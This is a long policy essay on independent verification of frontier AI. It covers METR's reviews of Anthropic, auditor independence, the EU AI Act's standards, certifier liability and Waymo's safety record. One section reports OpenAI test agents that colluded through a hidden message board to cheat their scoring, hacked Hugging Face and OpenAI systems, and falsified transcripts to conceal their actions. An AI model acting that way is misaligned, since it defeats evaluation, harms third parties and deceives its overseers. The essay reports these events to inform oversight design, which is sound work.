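The most detailed outside checks of frontier developers so far come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of them examined Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. A long section of the report argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The section is laid out much like an assurance case, with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably contain the harm if a model turned out to be misaligned.

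In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and training. The first reason will weaken as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

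In this review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found much of the justification inadequate. An assurance case has to justify its conclusion, so a regulator who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would badly misread the review. Under a licensing law that put the burden of proof on the developer, the same review could support refusing a license.

The review also had limits, which METR disclosed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. The veto is still a problem, because the public can't tell whether a company has blocked other, more damaging reviews.

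Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The update was published five days before the review. In it, the company said evaluators should be experts and should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture.

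METR published its first results under this arrangement in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR (2026) had also disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the same danger. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version.

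Evaluators gained more access, but more of what they saw was kept secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

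Anthropic has a point that publishing some evidence would help competitors or criminals. But in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop by relying on private judgment. Cotra also thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the agreed rules that accountants use to decide what counts as income when they audit a company. A partial remedy would be to give the unredacted report to a public authority with a duty of secrecy, so that at least one other body could challenge the evaluators' reasoning.

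### How independent is METR?

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

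METR's published criticisms are evidence against the charge that it simply approves what Anthropic does. But outsiders can't judge an auditor's honesty from its reports alone, which is why professions have rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier with legal responsibilities should have to follow similar rules. Because the field is small, these rules could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, since many have worked or lived alongside the people who build them.

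Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisors away, but Anthropic admits METR by choice. Even a government evaluator can depend on a developer's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute is a public body that doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it had no power to require access to the model.

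### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's other major check followed the attack by OpenAI's agents, which were trying to cheat their scoring system. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with the ExploitGym benchmark, which mistakenly included some impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

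OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. When their drafts noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300.

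The investigators checked whether their set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript that contained each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, as experiments in hiding what they had done. A verifier of AI agents may therefore need to check whether the agents have altered the evidence.

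The main weakness of the inquiry was its scope. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI set the dates. The investigators were not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published a separate 37-page account the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported, but METR hadn't seen it in advance and didn't check its claims. The inquiry therefore revealed a lot about the agents but little about whether OpenAI had been careful, which a court would ask in a negligence case.

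METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, draws attention to the credits because OpenAI was in effect helping to pay for an inquiry into itself. How the investigators used the credits may matter more than the amount. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents on the message board. METR warns that these AI analysts were often unreliable and that the investigators took some time to notice several of the analysts' errors.

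A public grant could have replaced the credits, but METR also needed help that only OpenAI could give. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit for its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turned off filters that had obstructed their analysis of hacking. Investigators could depend less on the developer by running a model with published weights on the developer's premises, but such models are less capable than the best closed ones, so the analysis might be worse.

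METR also admits that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report could discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. This worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. METR doesn't take fees, but it needs companies to let it back in, much as the auditors in Gujarat wanted plants to hire them again. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because a company couldn't punish a critical report by shutting out its author.

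### Checking procedures and checking systems

A law that requires an audit must also specify what the auditor examines. Many accounting and consulting firms could check whether a developer followed its own procedures, such as having biologists test every new model.

Far fewer people can assess the system itself, because the assessor has to judge whether the biologists' tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, whether the biologists tried hard enough, and whether the company drew the right conclusion.

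Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers. A yearly schedule suits audits of procedures, which tend to change slowly, but a developer may release several models between audits. Events such as a release or a large jump in ability should therefore trigger assessments of models.

The two kinds of check can't always be kept separate. An early-warning threshold is important in Anthropic's policy, so an auditor of the company's procedures would need to know whether its models had crossed it. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how likely that was, and reviewing paperwork could not have settled the question. A company can also revise its policy. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for such changes, but an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its policy has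 no basis for objecting when the policy changes.

An audit can also be too narrow to matter. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behavior. The group warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public.

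### Licensing the verifiers

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the many designs that legislators and companies have put forward. One of the most ambitious comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would decide how to achieve that outcome. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among regulators to attract the money and talent needed to invent better ways of overseeing AI.

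Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as plants did in Gujarat. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a lax regulator will lose its licence. The threat can work when the government sees results quickly, as it would with a billing agent's errors. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong.

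The way verifiers are paid can make them more reliable. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market in which governments pay regulators to catch unsafe behaviour by AI developers. They warn against rewarding regulators only when they catch such behaviour, because developers would adjust to how hard regulators look, and regulators would then have little reason to improve their methods. They recommend that governments reward a regulator unless it has missed something it should have caught. Similarly, in the second year of the Gujarat trial, auditors earned less when someone else's measurements contradicted theirs.

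Current legislation is less ambitious. The draft Great American AI Act would have licensed verifiers, and California's legislature passed SB 813 in August, under which the state would certify them. Another California bill, AB 1405, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditor misconduct. The British government set out plans for the profession in September 2025, including a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could later support professional certification. It also wants to clarify what information companies should give assessors.

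These measures could keep out incompetent verifiers and make it easier to expel dishonest ones. But a developer that still picks and pays its verifier would keep most of its influence. Congress went further with financial auditors in 2002, after a series of corporate scandals, by creating a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates those auditors and fines them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress didn't require them to change firms regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had urged it to.

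Graded levels of audit depth, like the four in *Frontier AI Auditing*, help readers judge how much to trust a favourable verdict. METR reached broadly reassuring conclusions about Anthropic both from reading a report and from working inside the company. A regulator should give more weight to the findings from inside the company, and this would be easier if auditors had to state the level of audit behind every verdict.

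The European Union takes a more direct approach to general-purpose models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can fine a company that refuses access. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. The table compares this power with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the verifier | Is access a legal right? | What is published |
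|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's ordinary audits | The plant | The plant | Yes | Reports go to the plant and regulator |
| Gujarat's trial | A central pool | Random assignment | Yes | Reports go to the plant and regulator |
| October review by Jurkovic and colleagues | METR, which by policy takes no fee | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | No | The review, subject to Anthropic's veto |
| Inquiry by METR at OpenAI | METR, with $400,000 in credits from OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | No | A report, subject to redaction by OpenAI |
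| Regulatory markets | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Set by the government | Set by the government |
| EU evaluation of a general-purpose model | The Commission | The Commission | Yes | Limited by confidentiality rules |

The Gujarat trial suggests combining several of these features. A government could charge frontier developers a fee, use the money to pay verifiers it chose, and give those verifiers a legal right to see the model and its records. A second team could then repeat part of the work. If there were too few private verifiers to choose from, the government would have to employ evaluators itself.

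### When a certifier pays for its mistakes

Another way to make verifiers careful is to let injured people sue them. The best-known test of this idea involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received the implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

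PIP chose and paid a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, to approve its quality system, and this approval allowed PIP to sell implants throughout the European Union. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone. TÜV checked the company's procedures but never tested the implants. PIP went into liquidation after the fraud came to light and couldn't compensate its victims, so many of them sued the certifier.

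Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, took her claim to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court held that certifiers had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, test products or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a product might break the rules. Whether a careless certifier owed patients damages depended on national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a certifier.

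French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. An important part of the French case was that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making, which TÜV could have noticed by checking PIP's purchasing records.

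The litigation suggests that a certifier is most likely to pay damages when it overlooks a warning that a careful certifier would have followed up. A certifier that carries out every step the law requires and still misses a fraud may owe nothing, so its liability depends heavily on which steps are required. The EU has since added steps for medical devices, including unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

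Lawsuits would probably make AI verifiers more careful too, but could also make them less informative. METR wrote openly that its evaluators weren't confident of detecting a higher risk. A verifier that feared a lawsuit might say this more often to protect itself, or refuse to assess frontier models at all.

Liability also gives a verifier little reason to be strict when it has few assets to lose. Suppose a verifier has $10 million in assets and earns $2 million a year from a developer. If a lenient report carries a 1% chance of a ruinous lawsuit, it costs the verifier an expected $100,000, far less than losing the client. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount that victims could recover, and the EU's AI Act already requires it of most outside bodies that certify high-risk systems. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the coverage of any policy a verifier could buy, as well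 as the developer's own assets.

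## Whether the law can state the properties it wants

Even an honest verifier can check a system only against a written requirement, and words such as "accurate" and "robust" are too vague to check on their own.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the largest attempt to write such requirements. It follows a method the EU has used since the 1980s for products such as toys and lifts. Legislators set general aims, private standards bodies work out the technical detail, and manufacturers check many of the products themselves.

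### From job applications to the CE mark

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, along with credit scoring and exam marking. Software for these uses can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as this software does.

For risk management, the company must first identify how the software could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including through misuse it can reasonably foresee. For example, the software might favour men because the employer's past hires were mostly men, or a busy recruiter might treat its scores as final decisions. The company must then reduce these risks and judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Before the sale, it must also test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds"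 defined in advance. The Act contains no such thresholds, so the company has to set them.

The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. To find out whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law generally restricts it from using. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, allows the company to use this information if no other data would work, provided it secures the data and deletes it afterwards. The amendment gives employers that use the software the same permission.

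The company then compiles technical documentation covering the design, the data, the signed test reports and the software's accuracy for particular groups of people. This file contains much of the evidence an assurance case would need, but the Act doesn't require the accompanying argument. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. For a ranking tool, the company does this itself. It checks its own quality management system and documentation, signs a declaration that the software complies, adds the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. It can then start selling, even if no official has read the documentation. A national authority can demand the documentation later, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever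 is higher.

The company must monitor the software in use and report serious incidents. A substantial change requires a new assessment. If the software keeps learning after the sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

### Which systems need an outside check

Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside organisation, which EU law calls a notified body. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the PIP breast implants. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's law.

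| System | Who assesses it before sale | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants, scores credit or marks exams | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as a medical device or lift | Depends on the product's own law; often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
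| General-purpose model | The developer assesses its own risks; no conformity assessment | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

A maker of facial-recognition software that follows the standards in full may therefore assess itself instead of using an outside inspector. Where the law covering a product gives its manufacturer a similar option, the 2026 amendment allows the manufacturer to use it only after also applying standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

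The amendment also changes who appoints some outside assessors. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, now oversees systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints a notified body to do it on the Commission's behalf, although the provider pays. This reduces the kind of client influence that did serious damage in Gujarat, but few systems are likely to qualify.

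### Standards that arrived late

The relevant standards are harmonised standards. The Commission requests them from recognised European standards bodies, reviews them and cites the ones it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. For AI, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations.

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a company that does so gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that disagrees has to prove that the system does not meet them. A company that uses its own methods has to show that they satisfy the Act.

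In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later extension. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared by then. It covers the provider's quality management system, so even full compliance creates no presumption that a company's software is accurate.

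The delay has several explanations. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre found that committee members had struggled to agree on which standards to write and what they should cover. Commission officials later blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the development of standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes a plan to have small groups of experts finish the drafts, and to publish a draft without a final vote if it passed the vote at the public consultation stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the consultation will then wait for the next version.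 Someone could therefore persuade the committee that a draft needs changing, and companies could still build their products to the unrevised text.

Legislators also postponed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The amendment of 8 July 2026 moved both to the dates in the table.

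The new dates matter even more because older systems are largely exempt. If the company first sells its ranking tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The exemption gives a private supplier a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the software fairer.

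### How accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the system's instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but the article gives no numbers for accuracy or resilience. Levy and Perl found no measurable definition of acceptable risk in the main American and Chinese frameworks either.

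The accuracy requirement leaves the company much freedom. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. Software that rejects everyone is right 90% of the time. Software that shortlists 150 people, 80 of them suitable, makes 90 mistakes and is right 91% of the time. The second program is far more useful, but a buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would think the two were almost equal. The buyer would learn more from a report that the second program finds 80% of the suitable candidates and that 53% of its shortlist is suitable.

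Even these figures depend on who counts as suitable. If the company uses past recruiters' decisions as the correct answers, the software scores well by imitating those recruiters, including any prejudices they had.

The standard meant to fill this gap, prEN 18229-2, is still in development. It covers accuracy and robustness, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. In its request, the Commission uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system performs its task, and treats the share of correct answers as only one way to measure it. The Commission also asks for suitable metrics and tools for particular kinds of system, where justified.

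A standard for every high-risk use can hardly set one acceptable error rate, because a rate that is tolerable when first screening job applications could be lethal in a medical device. The final text will probably tell companies how to choose a metric and justify a threshold instead. If so, the maker of the ranking tool will choose the threshold, and nobody outside the company will have to approve it before the tool is sold.

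Robustness could be easier to specify. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after trivial changes in wording or format. A ranking tool built on such a model might score the same CV differently in another font. A regulator could require that reformatting a CV move the candidate no more than five places in at least 99% of cases. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 independent tests without a failure would support the claim that a tool meets this requirement, with 95% confidence. Someone would still have to decide whether five places and 99% were good enough.

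Legislators can be more specific when they name a harmful output. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A tester can check directly whether an app produces such images. But if the app's maker didn't intend this use, the ban applies only when the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards qualify if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so even here the law does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

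### Who decides what is fair?

The disagreement over standards is sharpest when the property is fairness. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a company whose data classify 100 of the men and 50 of the women as suitable. The company's software shortlists 80% of the suitable people in each group and nobody else. Suitable men and women are equally likely to be shortlisted, but the software shortlists 16% of all the men and 8% of all the women.

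The company could still shortlist 120 people but take 60 from each group, or 12% of each. Then at most 60% of the suitable men would be shortlisted, while the women's list would include at least ten people rated unsuitable in the data. With these data, the software can't equalise both measures without abandoning accuracy. The right choice depends partly on why fewer women are rated suitable, which may result from discrimination.

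A draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, argues that the standard's interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means. She points to Facebook's job advertisements, which the campaign group Global Witness found reached men and women very unequally. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that Facebook's system was discriminatory. They could apply a general ban on discrimination to a particular case without a technical standard, whereas a standard has to settle at least part of the question in advance, for companies and situations its drafters haven't seen.

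Critics object to a private body drafting the standards. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, told Euronews (2025) that handing public policy on AI to such a body was "deeply problematic" because standards had never before dealt with matters such as fundamental rights and bias.

Outsiders also have difficulty seeing who influenced a draft. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint that the public could not see the AI committee's agendas, minutes or membership. She called these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law, and she asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's highest court had already ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest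 in access to finished harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). But a finished text doesn't show which alternatives the committee rejected, or who wanted them rejected.

Defenders of the system reply that elected legislators have already set the aims. The Commission sends observers to the committee's meetings and can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act, in which case following that standard gives no presumption of conformity. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications".

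Adler and Klaes want manufacturers to choose and justify their own safety measures. In a 2022 article for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, they recommended that the law concentrate on the top-level claims essential to safety. Legislators would struggle to keep finer details current, while a committee can revise a standard without a new act of Parliament.

Standards should soon become quicker to revise. Starting in late 2026, CEN will normally publish all its standards directly after a successful consultation and hold a final vote only if the committee makes technical changes, according to its *Improving the EN Development Process*. The Commission has also proposed a new law to replace the current rules on European standards, as Adach reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

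These replies work better for measurement than for value judgements. Engineers are the right people to decide how to reformat a CV for a robustness test, but they have no special authority to decide how many suitable men a company may turn away to shortlist equal shares of men and women. Faster procedures with fewer votes weaken their authority further. Levy and Perl's proposal divides the work sensibly, because a public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and technical experts would check it.

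Public authorities have set numerical standards for hiring before. In 1978 American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is a warning sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example, women's rate is half of men's, so the software would fail. The rule is crude, and a small sample can fall below the threshold by chance. But anyone can calculate the result, and people who object to the threshold know which officials are responsible for it.

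### Rules for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and the Commission hadn't requested any by October 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Under the code, a developer defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. The code also requires outside evaluators in many cases. Most leading developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta declined. The developer in the biological-weapons example would therefore choose the limit *T* that its safety case has to meet, subject to the Commission's objections.

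Much of the code concerns how a company works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment and includes a detailed checklist for it. The commitment requires a developer to make particular people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. An inspector could easily confirm that a company had appointed these people, but not that they would stop a dangerous release.

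Developers that follow the code get no presumption of conformity. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer, up to the same maximum that applies to the ranking tool. The Commission can therefore reject a developer's definition of acceptable risk, but only after the developer has set it, and without an agreed number to compare it with.

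The AI Office has stronger inspection powers over products that developers build on their own models. It can enter companies' premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties on those that resist. If OpenAI used one of its own models to build and sell a tool for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would supervise the tool. An unrelated start-up selling a similar tool built on the same model would usually answer to a national authority.

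The Commission's first known actions concern the incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

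The companies may have a defence that doesn't depend on how safe their models are, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in question. But the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that "may stem from the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. If the exemption prevails, the Commission would have little power over a model that a company tests but hasn't yet released, even if the model attacks someone else's computers during the test.

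## How the three have worked for driverless cars

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody knows yet how well they will work. Driverless cars already have a record with all three instruments. In California, a company needs permits to run them, people they injure can sue, and the largest operator, Waymo, publishes detailed evidence about its cars' safety. Waymo sells rides in driverless cars and is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

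### Waymo's safety case and crash record

Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software. The top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Engineers break this down by type of hazard, covering the vehicle's hardware, its driving and the company's operations, and set criteria that each new version has to meet. They also compare how well the software and a model of a sober, attentive human driver avoid collisions. In one study, researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

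Waymo has published its methods but not the full safety case for any release, so outsiders mostly judge the company by its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in about 180 crashes that injured someone, while average human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent than for human drivers. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury, regardless of who was at fault.

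| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, but the human baseline is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the baseline. Waymo starts with police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adds an allowance for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which federal researchers estimate make up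 32% of all injury crashes. Without that allowance, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' driverless cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate.

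The two studies found similar improvements but different crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues' human baseline is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half the baseline in Waymo's study, partly because they made no allowance for unreported crashes and covered wider areas. Waymo has 55% fewer injury crashes even when this low baseline is compared with Waymo's fuller count of its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles, although the periods and cities don't match exactly.

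Other criticisms concern what the comparison means. The human baseline includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The Waymo was empty in nearly half of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by the same 82%, and that these don't depend on whether anyone is aboard. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures combine every version of the software since the service began, so they can't show that the latest version is as good as the earlier ones.

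No such comparison is possible for other companies. They must report crashes to the federal government, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that they don't have to report how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, and a company with a bad record would have little reason to do the same.

### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 275 million miles without a death. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

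Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to that figure, but by the end of 2025 two people had died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these two. That raises the required distance to about 580 million miles.

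The national death rate may also be the wrong baseline, since it includes motorways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues' data imply that on ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, about 2.2 vehicles are involved in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles. A fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 286 million miles to show that its rate was lower than that. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. More ambitious claims require many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing it.

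RAND's *Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving alone could never establish safety before sale, and recommended rules that change as evidence comes in, starting with pilot services. Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured much sooner. Showing an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury. A regulator can therefore let a small fleet start, check its injury record and allow it to grow. California has done something close to this.

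### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides in them. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, and six had received permits to test without one.

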